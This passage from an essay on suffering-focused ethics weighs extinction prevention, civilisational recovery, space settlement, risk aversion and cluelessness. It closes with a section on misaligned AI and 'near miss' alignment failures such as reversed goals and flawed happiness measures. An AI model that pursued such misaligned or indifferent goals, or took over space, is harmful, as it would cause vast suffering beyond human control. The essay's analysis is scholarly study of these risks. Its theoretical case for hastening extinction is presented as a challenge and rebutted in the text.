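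The thresholds fall slightly if a failure to recover would also leave suffering behind, for instance among wild animals. If it left 2 units of suffering, the thresholds would be about 1.06 and 1.20. The probability of the catastrophe doesn't affect the thresholds, because lowering it reduces the benefit and the harm of prevention by the same proportion. Later collapses don't affect them either, provided that a rebuilt civilisation would be as prone to collapse as ours.

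Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, though he isn't very confident. He still tentatively concludes that preventing these catastrophes raises expected suffering, because the greater chance of space settlement outweighs the gains in stability and values. With *r* at 0.80 or above, this implies he expects the rebuilt civilisation to be less than 25% worse.

He also says that preventing all biological and nuclear catastrophes would make settlement 10 to 20% more likely. This seems too high unless such a catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain. If the chance of one is 30%, preventing it would make settlement only about 2 to 6% more likely.

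These calculations cover only the distant future. A collapse would also kill or impoverish billions of people, so Gloor expects most plausible moral views to favour the current trajectory very strongly. Tomasik adds that even someone who concluded that catastrophes reduced suffering in the long run should never support them.

### Whether survivors would recover

Few people have studied recovery. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. Her *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* examines three catastrophes of increasing severity.

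In the first scenario, half of humanity dies but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects the survivors to live on stored food and other supplies for between one and ten years, long enough to learn to farm, hunt and gather. Between one and two billion people already practise subsistence farming, and she thinks at least a tenth of them could keep farming without modern infrastructure. She considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely".

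The second catastrophe kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and cools the climate, as a nuclear winter might. The third kills 99.99% and leaves about 800,000 survivors. Rodriguez considers extinction very unlikely in the second case and fairly unlikely in the third. She expects extinction to become more likely than survival once the number of survivors falls below a threshold somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

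Her main reason is that survivors would live in scattered groups, all of which would have to die out. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the chance of losing every group rises to 45%, although Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that groups so large would be so fragile.

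An important assumption here is that groups of survivors face independent risks. A drought affects one region, but a long nuclear winter or a disease that people carry between groups could threaten many at once. Survivors might also lack the skills they need. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where local Inuit knew how to hunt and live. Rodriguez describes her work as a first step, and she spent only five to ten hours considering how survivors of the mildest catastrophe would manage without food, water and power systems.

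She estimates only the chance of extinction within about a generation, so *r* also depends on whether the survivors' descendants would rebuild industry. Tomasik points out that civilisations arose independently in several parts of the world, but no industrial revolution has occurred in complete isolation. He expects written records to survive and thinks military competition would push people to develop technology again. The main difficulty might be a shortage of easily mined metals and fossil fuels. Hanson thinks this would matter little because past growth rates don't seem to have depended much on resources, but Tomasik replies that growth may be impossible below some minimum level of resources.

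A higher chance of recovery, *r*, strengthens the suffering-focused case for prevention. If *r* is 0.99, a rebuilt civilisation needs to be only about 1% worse than ours for prevention to reduce suffering. The case is weaker for weapons that would probably kill everyone if they caused a catastrophe. If half of the catastrophes from an engineered disease ended in extinction, *r* would be at most 0.5 and the rebuilt civilisation would have to be at least twice as bad as ours. Risks of this kind were the main reason Tomasik stopped supporting prevention in 2015.

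### Values and politics after a collapse

Tomasik's original case for prevention was that catastrophes make war more likely and compromise harder. Wars encourage governments to develop technology quickly, take risks to get it first and distrust their rivals. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and conflicts with neighbours led India and Pakistan to develop their own. Tomasik fears that a similar race to build advanced AI would leave little room for concern about suffering. He guesses that a future shaped by such a race might be 10% to 100% worse than a cautious and cooperative one, or even 1,000% worse.

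These guesses do not directly give *k*, because our civilisation might also race and a rebuilt one might not. As an example with invented odds, suppose ours has a 40% chance of a race and a rebuilt one has 60%.

| How much worse a race makes the future | *k* | Does prevention reduce suffering if *r* = 0.93 (threshold 1.075)? | And if *r* = 0.80 (threshold 1.25)? |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | No | No |
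| 50% | 1.083 | Barely | No |
| 100% | 1.14 | Yes | No |
| 1,000% | 1.40 | Yes | Yes |

Even if a collapse would make a race considerably more likely, suffering-focused views may therefore not justify preventing the collapse, unless the race would be extremely harmful or recovery is very likely.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely partly on the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that values would be worse after a collapse. He argues that recent social progress has been unusually promising compared with most of history, and that nobody understands its causes well enough to be confident it would resume after an interruption. Tomasik similarly compares a collapse to rolling the dice again, with results that could be somewhat better but also much worse. He thinks technology is more certain to return than democracy, because military competition rewards technology under any form of government. People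 who are poor and afraid may also have little sympathy to spare for animals or digital minds.

A rebuilt civilisation might also turn out better than ours. Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that survivors would have to learn to cooperate before they could settle space, which might make them more peaceful than us. Tomasik replies that a dictatorship could suppress fighting, or that people might be loyal to their own group but care little about outsiders. A civilisation with less oil might have fewer authoritarian governments, although researchers dispute whether oil encourages them. Gloor adds that scarce fuel could slow technological progress and give people longer to mature socially, but the extra time might also make them more conformist.

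Christiano expects a rebuilt civilisation to recover most of "Earth's altruistic potential". He thinks any civilisation that keeps reflecting will probably arrive at very good values, and he is willing to give up preferences peculiar to himself or his culture. If he is right about where reflection leads, *k* is close to 1. That would reassure someone who expects human settlement to be good, but someone who fears it would gain nothing in the long run by preventing the collapse.

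Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing global catastrophes has roughly half as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. If global catastrophes are ten times as likely as extinction, each one would do 5% as much long-term damage. They consider the effects of such catastrophes, including worse values and a greater risk of misaligned AI, to be bad by most moral standards and relevant even to people who focus strongly on reducing suffering.

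DiGiovanni replies that work aimed at preventing extinction is unlikely to be the most efficient way to prevent smaller catastrophes. Many longtermists concentrate on AI because pandemics and nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so they can't count preventing those catastrophes as a benefit of all their work. He thinks a collapse would slightly lower the chance of reaching the technology that makes astronomical suffering possible. But values and institutions might then return to a worse historical average, so he thinks preventing the catastrophes most damaging to global cooperation may still be worthwhile for suffering-focused people.

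### Shelters, archives and emergency food

Shelters and other measures that help people recover raise *r*, but unlike measures that prevent a catastrophe, they do nothing to stop the war, poverty and distrust that could make a rebuilt civilisation worse. Tomasik therefore says his case for preventing catastrophes does not extend to shelters or space colonies, except perhaps where they also keep society stable during smaller disasters. He adds that people who feel protected may take more risks.

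Suppose our civilisation would cause 10 units of suffering and a rebuilt one 13, and *r* is 0.85. The table compares several measures.

| Measure | Chance of recovery | Suffering in rebuilt civilisation | Expected suffering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.85 | 13 | 11.05 |
| Shelter that only aids recovery | 0.90 | 13 | 11.70 |
| Food that only improves recovery | 0.85 | 12 | 10.20 |
| Food that does both | 0.90 | 12 | 10.80 |
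| Prevention of the catastrophe | Not needed | None | 10.00 |

Preventing the catastrophe avoids more suffering, and building a shelter adds more, the worse a rebuilt civilisation would be. Both are still good in the view of someone who thinks the rebuilt civilisation would be worth having. If she values our civilisation at 50 units and a rebuilt one at 40, preventing the catastrophe adds 16 units and the shelter adds 2.

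Rodriguez's work suggests that shelters would rarely prevent extinction, because hundreds of thousands of people or more would survive most catastrophes without them. But repopulating Earth would take only about 100 to 1,000 people, so a few well-isolated shelters could prevent extinction if a disease killed nearly everyone else. Shelters also do the most to raise the chance of later space settlement in these cases.

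Stored knowledge would probably raise *r* less, because books and other records would survive in many places. Tomasik thinks rebuilders are more likely to lack resources and social organisation than information. The Franklin expedition suggests that practical instruction in local farming and hunting might be more useful at first than an archive of advanced science. An archive might also help people rebuild better institutions, but they would have to choose to use it.

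Alternative foods, which people could produce when dust or smoke blocks the sun, are harder to classify. Gloor thinks they might speed up recovery without making it much more likely, so people would rebuild from a higher starting point. This could be safer if more institutions had survived. A reader of his post replied that the main benefit might be to prevent the collapse, by feeding people before governments fail. In that case they would work more like prevention than like a shelter. Gloor accepts that such effects complicate the assessment, but he doesn't consider any of these measures promising for reducing s-risks.

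He also notes that people alive today have strong personal reasons to prevent a collapse, for themselves and their families, whereas the chance that civilisation recovers many generations after a collapse matters mainly to people with an altruistic concern for the far future.

### Settlements on other planets

A settlement on another planet is a refuge that a war or pandemic on Earth might not reach. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction over some period, and an independent colony would survive half of the disasters that killed everyone on Earth. The chance of extinction falls to 5%. But if six of those ten percentage points come from an AI that would follow the settlers, the colony halves only the other four, and the chance falls to 8%.

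The colony would also have to survive without supplies from Earth. Even a damaged Earth would have advantages over Mars, such as breathable air. Rodriguez expects parts of the Southern Hemisphere to remain suitable for farming even after a nuclear winter in the north. Shelters on Earth could therefore provide much of the same protection sooner and more cheaply. Colonies have a clearer advantage against disasters that make all of Earth uninhabitable.

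Suffering-focused people worry more that a first colony might lead to interstellar settlement, which could bring astronomical suffering. Gloor mentions only one way humanity might cause suffering on that scale without leaving Earth, which is to use all the energy available there to run digital minds. Even that suffering would be tiny compared with what a civilisation could cause by doing the same around every star it could reach.

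A small colony would itself add little suffering, but it could make interstellar settlement more likely. Suppose an Earth-bound future contains 1 unit of suffering and an interstellar one contains 1,000. Suppose also that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 50% chance of settling other stars. Expected suffering is then 0.80 × (0.50 × 1,000 + 0.50 × 1), or about 400 units. If a colony raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, expected suffering rises by about 10 units. If the experience of building the colony also raises survivors' chance of reaching the stars by one percentage point, the total increase is about 18 units. To cancel that increase, the colony would have to reduce suffering in the futures where humanity survives by about 4%.

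The philosopher Émile Torres (2018) argues in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* that settlement would lead to war. Settlers in different places would develop different cultures, and eventually different bodies and minds. They would find it hard to understand or trust one another, and they would be too far apart for any central government to keep the peace. Each settlement would then have a reason to strike first, with weapons far more powerful than today's. Torres concludes that humanity should put off colonising space.

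In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney warns of dangers from settling the solar system. The rockets that carry spacecraft can also carry nuclear weapons, and the technology to deflect an asteroid from Earth could direct one towards it. Colonies might become independent and hostile. He would give up colonisation but keep using space for purposes that make Earth safer, such as monitoring arms control agreements. If he is right, settlement could raise extinction risk while people are relying on it to lower that risk.

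Milan Ćirković (2019), an astronomer, answers Torres in *Space Colonization Remains the Only Long-Term Option for Humanity*. He accepts that planners should consider s-risks but finds the prediction of endless war unconvincing, and he fears that such warnings could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Distance may also discourage war, since an attack across many light years would take a lot of resources and settlers could find unclaimed ones nearer home. That is a good reason to doubt wars of conquest, but it is a weaker answer to Torres, who expects settlers to attack out of fear.

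Interstellar war could also increase or reduce suffering. A weapon that instantly destroyed a settlement would end any suffering and happiness there, while a long war could create vast numbers of suffering soldiers and workers. A peaceful civilisation could still cause suffering by spreading wildlife or exploiting digital minds. Torres's argument therefore supports a suffering-focused case against settlement most strongly if wars between settlers would be long and would prevent them from improving conditions for anyone else.

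Delaying space settlement may appeal to people on both sides because so little territory would be lost. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a 10,000-year delay would need to lower the risk by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. But humanity could go extinct while it waits. If the risk is one in 10,000 for each year it is confined to Earth, a 1,000-year delay carries an almost 10% chance of extinction.

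## Risk aversion, consent and deep uncertainty

The calculations so far multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. A person can object to this method because she is averse to risk, because the people in danger have not agreed to it, or because she thinks nobody can estimate the probabilities.

### How risk aversion changes the calculation

Pettigrew explains risk aversion with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

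The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits Sheila's choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. Sheila ranks the outcomes of an option from worst to best and starts with the value of the worst. She then adds each step up to a better outcome, weighted by her chance of doing at least that well, after passing that chance through a risk function *R*. If three outcomes have values *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

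value of the option = *u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂)

If *R* leaves every probability unchanged, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use *R*(*p*) = *p* × √*p*. Sheila's even chance of 100 birds is then worth about 35, so she takes the certain 49. Pettigrew considers this a moderate degree of risk aversion.

He applies the theory to a donor who can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation seeks a peaceful, painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure. The long happy and long miserable futures both last a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. The table shows what each future contributes to the total if the donor does nothing.

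| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value (trillions) | Contribution with risk weighting (trillions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.32 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 | −1.5 |
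| Total | | | 99.1 | −1.1 |

In ordinary expected value, the miserable future cancels only 1% of the happy one's value. Risk weighting divides the happy future's contribution by about 300 and increases the miserable one's by half, which makes the gamble on survival worse than certain extinction. When comparing these two futures, this has the same effect as an exchange rate of about 470 to 1, although Pettigrew assumes that pain can be only as bad as pleasure is good.

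Each donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. By expected value, donating to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units, and donating to the Quiet End Foundation removes about a billion. With risk weighting, the first donation lowers the total by about 9 million units and the second raises it by the same amount. A donor who accepted the theory and these numbers would have to rank hastening extinction above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing extinction.

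Pettigrew offers this as a theoretical challenge. He expects many readers to think the conclusion refutes the longtermist premises behind it, but he is agnostic himself. He hopes readers will think harder about risk rather than redirect their donations.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

The ranking holds whatever the chance of extinction. Counting animals and digital minds can strengthen it, because they would add to the stakes in both long futures but hardly at all if humanity soon died out. Art and knowledge might make the happy future better with no matching loss in the miserable one. With a power of 1.5, the ranking holds even if they make the happy future 2.5 times as valuable, and with a power of 1.6 it holds at 8 times. Pettigrew finds the ranking less secure if both charities also spend money to improve the futures in which humanity survives. With a power of 1.5, the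 Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead as the size of that improvement increases. With a power of 1.7, which is only slightly more risk-averse, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead unless the improvement is much larger.

The result also depends on how unlikely the long happy future is. If its chance were 1 in 1,000, and the long miserable future were still a hundred times less likely, the Happy Future Fund would rank higher. The ranking reverses when the chance of the long happy future is roughly 1 in 10,000.

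The choice of risk function matters even more. Multiplying by √*p* cuts the value of Sheila's even chance by only 30%, but it cuts the value of a one-in-100,000 chance by 99.7%. A different function, *R*(*p*) = 0.41*p* + 0.59*p*², also gives her gamble a value of about 35 birds, but it gives the gamble on survival a value of about plus 40 trillion. Someone can therefore be moderately risk-averse in everyday choices without having to accept Pettigrew's conclusion. It requires a specific and severe attitude towards very small chances of very good outcomes, and that attitude can't be inferred from choices between nature reserves.

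Critics of Buchak's theory also point out that risk-averse people can make a pair of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than another pair would. Suppose Sheila makes a second trip, again choosing between 49 certain species and a gamble on 100 or none, but this gamble pays off exactly when the first one fails. If she chooses the certain 49 both times, she sees 98 species, while taking both gambles would guarantee her 100. In the January 2022 version of his paper, Pettigrew answers that if she knows both choices are coming, she can plan for them together, and the theory will then lead her to take both gambles.

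### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew's first argument applies only to risk-averse donors, so he adds a second. In his example, eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous slope, and the leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue. Five would accept the risk of serious injury for a chance at the summit, and three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He infers that when a decision might seriously harm other people, the decision-maker should combine their attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the most cautious. Since most people seem to be risk-averse and future people probably will be too, even a donor who enjoys risk might have to choose as a cautious person would. The Effective Altruism Forum post *longtermism risk and extinction* accepts his conclusion only for donors who are sufficiently risk-averse.

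Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest instead that the leader in the hiking case may have a duty not to expose her companions to serious harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that this duty fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle, not that it exists.

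They also argue that his principle breaks down when a decision affects who will exist. For example, a woman might choose between having a child in her turbulent twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and having a different child in her stable thirties, who is certain to have a satisfactory one. The first child would grow up cautious, an attitude that favours waiting, while the second would grow up to love risk, an attitude that favours the gamble. Whichever child she has, the principle implies that she should have had the other.

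Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's method does not really respect people's attitudes to risk. He imagines two ways of sharing out lottery prizes between two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. The first gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million. The second gives Afryea an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and gives Beom-seok an 11% chance of $1 million. Mogensen matches the prizes to the tickets so that, whichever ticket comes up, both arrangements pay out the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Total welfare is therefore always the same under both, so someone who applies a risk function to the total, as Pettigrew does, will be indifferent between them, even though Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer the first.

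Respecting Afryea's attitude requires asking how good each gamble is for her. Mogensen thinks this question has no answer for someone whose existence depends on how things turn out, because a person who never exists has no level of welfare. Almost everyone in the far future is in that position. In reply to Mogensen's draft, Pettigrew argued that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to other people, since morality already settles how good each outcome is. He addressed his argument to consequentialists. Mogensen answers that such a requirement must come from some ideal of respect for persons, and that strict consequentialists have no reason to accept that ideal because they think only good outcomes matter.

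### What a risk-averse person should do

Even a very risk-averse person has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that she work directly against whatever could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Suppose she can lower the chance of a miserable future by one in a billion. On Pettigrew's own values, shifting that probability to a mediocre or happy future is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever her attitude to risk. Hastening extinction would be worth considering only if it were much more effective, and they doubt that it could be. Nobody could realistically get everyone to stop having children, so any attempt would probably involve violence or disaster. An attempt that failed to kill everyone could leave the survivors in a worse world and make the miserable future more likely.

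Risk aversion is also different from concern about suffering. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show this with an example of two inhabited planets, ours and a neighbour. There is a 30% chance that both civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each. An empty planet is worth 0. Humanity can die out now, or wait and see whether it can develop the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet, and then die out as well. There is a 50% chance that developing the means is possible.

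With *R*(*p*) = *p*², dying out now has a value of −2 and waiting −15.5. Waiting halves the chance of the neighbouring dystopia, from 30% to 15%, but it also halves the chance of the utopia, and the second change counts for more under this risk function. A person who wanted above all to prevent suffering would wait, because surviving humans might be able to prevent it elsewhere. The argument that humanity should survive to rescue others therefore appeals to suffering-focused people but not necessarily to risk-averse ones.

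### Risks that the victims have not accepted

Knutsson's argument centers on consent, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh used to explain the hiking case. He draws on the ethics of risk rather than starting from a general moral theory. In the ethics of risk, several factors make it harder to justify exposing someone to danger: the possible harm is severe, the person has not agreed, someone else would benefit, and the beneficiary is the one who decides.

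He adds that risking great harm is especially hard to justify for a pure benefit, one that does not reduce anything bad. A driver may speed slightly to get an injured stranger to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, even though this puts pedestrians in a little more danger, but she may not impose the same risk just to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson thinks that settling space to create vast numbers of happy beings has all these features. Future beings cannot consent, and their suffering might be more intense than anything possible today. The good and bad futures would also contain different individuals, so the victims of a bad future would never have had a chance at the happiness used to justify the gamble. He is also unsympathetic to goods that belong to nobody in particular, such as the flourishing of civilisation, and compares them to the national glory for which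 governments have sacrificed innocent people.

This reasoning is strongest for beings who could only have been miserable, such as digital workers whose design makes them suffer. It is weaker for a mostly happy future in which 1% of people suffer greatly through bad luck. Each of those people began life with a good chance of happiness, so whoever bore the risk also stood to benefit. They didn't consent, but no child consents to being born, so an argument against creating them despite the risk also counts against having children. This would not trouble Knutsson, who describes not creating new beings as an exceptionally effective way to protect them from disaster. People who think having children is usually permissible will need a weaker version of his principle.

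Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. Examples include preventing great wars and some AI safety work. Someone who accepts this could support a treaty that prevents war but might have to reject a shelter whose only effect is to help humanity survive into a dangerous future.

### People alive today

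Most people who would die in a sudden extinction have not consented to that either. Saving them prevents harm, including death and often great pain, so it is not a pure benefit. Knutsson accepts this, but he thinks deaths in an extinction should count roughly as they would in any other mass death, with no extra weight for the fact that nobody survives. On this view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million only because there are more of them.

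Living people still have substantial claims. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion, lowering its chance by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation. Suppose that survival also carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a future with a trillion miserable lives. That reduction in risk then also adds 1,000 expected miserable lives, or a million if the future contains a million billion. Adding up expected lives would therefore let a large enough future override the interests of everyone alive. But Knutsson himself says that larger benefits to others are not enough to justify exposing someone to extreme harm without consent. Living people could object on similar grounds if others left them to die because the expected benefits to others were larger.

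He also raises a concern about self-interest. When a group saves itself in a way that exposes later generations to terrible risks, it both makes the decision and receives the benefit, like a person who endangers someone else to make a fortune. The comparison seems too harsh, because people who try to survive a pandemic are trying to avoid death, and most do not intend to create a large or dangerous future. A strict ban on increasing the risk to future beings would also forbid ordinary medicine, because the people doctors save may have descendants. The word "generally" in his conclusion avoids this result but leaves open how much added risk is acceptable.

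Letting humanity die out might also wrong the people who die. Knutsson suggests that failing to act may count less than creating a risk, or not at all, and gives the example of an adult who decides not to have another child. He does not rely on this suggestion, and another of his examples counts against applying it to the people who die. An inspector who skips an aeroplane's safety checks clearly puts its passengers at risk, although she has only failed to act. Governments have a comparable responsibility to protect their citizens from wars and epidemics. The distinction between failing to act and creating a risk is more plausible for people who will never be born, because nobody exists who misses out on those lives.

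### When the probabilities themselves are unclear

A risk-averse person can still assign a probability to each possible future. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this for the far future. They recommend imprecise probabilities, which replace a single number with the range of numbers that the evidence reasonably supports.

Suppose that a good surviving future is worth 100 units, a bad one −100, and extinction 0. Someone who thinks survival has a 40% chance of leading to the bad future gives it an expected value of 20 units. But if her evidence only narrows that chance to between 20% and 60%, the expected value ranges from −20 to 60. She then cannot say whether preventing extinction is good or bad in expectation, which philosophers call cluelessness.

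Her decision then depends on which rule she applies to the range of probabilities. Under a rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option does better on every probability in the range, so she may either prevent extinction or not. She prefers extinction if she judges survival by its least favourable probability, and survival if she judges it by the most favourable. The range alone doesn't support any of these rules over the others.

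Cluelessness is different from thinking two options equally good. If survival and extinction were equally good, adding 5 units to the value of survival would make it the better option. Here it only moves the range to between −15 and 65, which still includes zero. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen used this kind of reasoning to question whether donors must prefer a charity that distributes malaria nets to one that grants the wishes of sick children. The nets do far more measurable good, but if the indirect long-run effects are much larger and unpredictable, it may be that neither donation is better on every reasonable set of probabilities.

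DiGiovanni took the argument further in a series of essays in 2025 on what he calls unawareness. People have never thought of many possible consequences of their actions, and they understand others only vaguely. Someone in 1900 who listed the reasons for and against human survival would not have considered nuclear weapons or digital minds. A range based only on the possibilities we know about would therefore be too narrow. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to help everyone impartially should suspend judgement about which strategies are better overall. This conclusion applies to work on s-risks as well as work on extinction, so it does not support the suffering-focused position he took in 2021.

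### Replies to cluelessness

Whether someone is clueless depends partly on her values. If she weighs suffering ten times as heavily, the bad future is worth −1,000, and survival is bad at every probability from 20% to 60%. If she weighs happiness and suffering equally but is confident that a bad future is less likely than a good one, survival is good at every probability she considers. DiGiovanni would reply that such confidence is unjustified, but it is hard to show that her range of expected values must include zero when nobody can list the possibilities it should cover.

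Other critics argue that people should settle on a single best guess. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same uncertain event. One pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't, while the other pays $15 if it doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. Someone whose probability for the event runs from 10% to 80% may reject both bets, because each looks bad at one end of the range. A defender of using ranges can answer, as Pettigrew did for Sheila, that a person who knows both offers are coming will plan to accept both. But if 35% and 55% fit the evidence equally well, settling on a best guess makes the decision about human survival depend on a number that the person has more or less made up.

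The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that unknown effects cancel out when there is no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one, as when someone wonders whether stepping aside for a stranger will change who is born centuries later. She thinks the argument fails when people have specific reasons on both sides that they can't weigh against each other. Extinction prevention is a case of this second kind, since survival could lead to the relief of animal suffering or to its spread across many planets.

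Keeping humanity alive so that later people can work out the answer doesn't avoid the problem either, because nobody knows whether they would use it well.

Someone who accepts cluelessness about the far future can still act on the consequences she can assess. Preventing an engineered pandemic would save people alive today from a painful death, which may be reason enough to do it. But she has to decide whose interests to count, because many of the people she saves will eat animals from factory farms.

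## AI alignment and its near misses

A nuclear war or pandemic that killed everyone would halt technological progress on Earth, perhaps for good. An AI that killed everyone could continue that progress and settle space, since more matter and energy would help it reach almost any goal. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* therefore treats AI separately from other causes of extinction. Gloor adds that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would probably have more stable goals than any person or constitution, so its mistakes could last for millions or billions of years.

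AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, can raise or lower expected suffering, depending on how much suffering a misaligned AI would cause. In the earlier example of a pandemic programme, survival led to 10 units of suffering and extinction to 2, so each percentage point added to the chance of survival raised expected suffering by 0.08 units. Suppose that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, settle space and cause 12 units of suffering. Shifting one percentage point of probability from that outcome to human survival then reduces expected suffering by 0.02 units. If the AI would cause only 8 units, the same shift adds 0.02 units, a quarter of the increase from the pandemic programme.

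### Minds that an indifferent AI might create

An AI could cause suffering without having it as a goal. Gloor expects that an AI that gives no weight to suffering would create minds that suffer whenever they offer even a slight benefit. Besides the worker robots and simulations mentioned earlier, it might run smaller programs inside itself that can feel. Some powerful ways of learning may involve suffering. Simulating the evolution of life could help the AI predict how alien civilisations behave, but a detailed enough simulation could contain generations of suffering animals.

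If several AIs competed for control, they might create even more such minds. Each AI would have to model its rivals and react quickly, and these abilities may be relevant to sentience. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but Gloor argues that the number of possible minds is so large that the risk is important even if our credence that it can is 5% or less.

An AI that cared about suffering would give up some progress on its other goals to avoid it. It could run fewer or less detailed simulations and build slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. Successful alignment could therefore keep humanity alive and prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause as a side effect.

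In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik questions whether a misaligned AI would cause more suffering than humans. It would probably have less empathy, but it would create minds only where they were useful, while humans might also create minds for their own sake. Gloor agrees that humanity's interest in sentient life could lead an AI with human values to create suffering that nobody noticed.

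In the earlier example, the civilisation with 1,000 units of resources would cause only slightly more suffering than an indifferent AI with the same resources. Its other projects caused 959 units of suffering as a side effect and its deliberately miserable minds experienced 100, a total of 1,059. An AI that spent all 1,000 units on projects with the same side effects per unit would cause 1,000. If concern for digital workers cut the civilisation's side effects by more than about 6%, the human future would contain less suffering than the AI's. It would also contain 4,000 units of happiness, so people with low exchange rates would prefer it even without that cut.

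### Four kinds of near miss

Alignment work also changes how AI projects fail. An AI with a more or less random goal would have no reason to maximise suffering, but one that had learned most of what people value would treat suffering as important. An error could then make it pursue suffering or misunderstand what counts as suffering. Gloor coined "aligned-ish AI" for the outcomes that alignment work makes more likely, both successes and near misses.

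One kind of near miss starts with a flawed specification of happiness. Suppose designers tell an AI to create as many happy minds as possible and give it a measure of happiness that works on every human they test. The AI then searches among minds unlike any human mind and finds a design that needs few resources and scores extremely well. If the measure fails for that design, the AI could fill galaxies with minds that score as happy but suffer. A similar mistake in a paperclip-making AI would produce defective paperclips. Gloor thinks most flawed specifications would cause about as much suffering as an ordinary misaligned AI, but a few might cause far more.

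A reversed goal would lead to suffering more directly. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that ranks every possible outcome by an exact description of human values, *V*. If an error makes it pursue −*V*, it will seek the outcome people would consider worst. The better *V* describes human values, the more accurately the reversed AI can find that outcome. A paperclip maximiser with a reversed goal would only get rid of paperclips.

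Alignment can also succeed technically and still serve cruel or careless people. Those in power might follow an ideology based on hatred of some group. Gloor also considers a distorted libertarianism that gives everyone an enormous share of the universe to use as they like. If one person in a million were a sadist, sadists would control a millionth of all resources. In a future with room for 10³⁵ beings, the illustrative figure used earlier, their share would be enough for 10²⁹ victims.

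Finally, well-meaning people might give an AI permanent values that leave out some minds. Gloor's examples include simple digital minds comparable to insects, animals in nature simulations run for aesthetic reasons, and characters in virtual reality games. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, published in July 2026, treats uncontrolled AI with flawed human values as a category of suffering risk separate from misuse and misalignment. It argues that aligning powerful AI with present values could make their moral blind spots permanent.

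Humans may go extinct in the first two kinds of near miss, but they could survive in a world where AI serves cruel people or where digital minds are neglected. Alignment work could therefore lower extinction risk without removing these last two dangers. Rivals of an AI with human values could also threaten what it values, which is a problem for the study of conflict between AIs.

### How common near misses would have to be

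Whether these dangers outweigh the benefits depends on how often near misses would happen and how bad they would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aligned future contains 2 units of suffering, a future under an indifferent AI contains 10, and the worst kind of near miss contains 1,000. A research programme lowers the probability of an indifferent AI by ten percentage points, raising the probability of an aligned future by 9.9 points and that of the near miss by 0.1.

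The successes remove 0.099 × 8, or about 0.79, units of expected suffering, while the near misses add 0.001 × 990, or 0.99. Expected suffering rises by about 0.2 units, although 99% of the futures the programme changes turn out well. To reduce expected suffering, the programme would have to produce fewer than one near miss for every 125 futures it changes.

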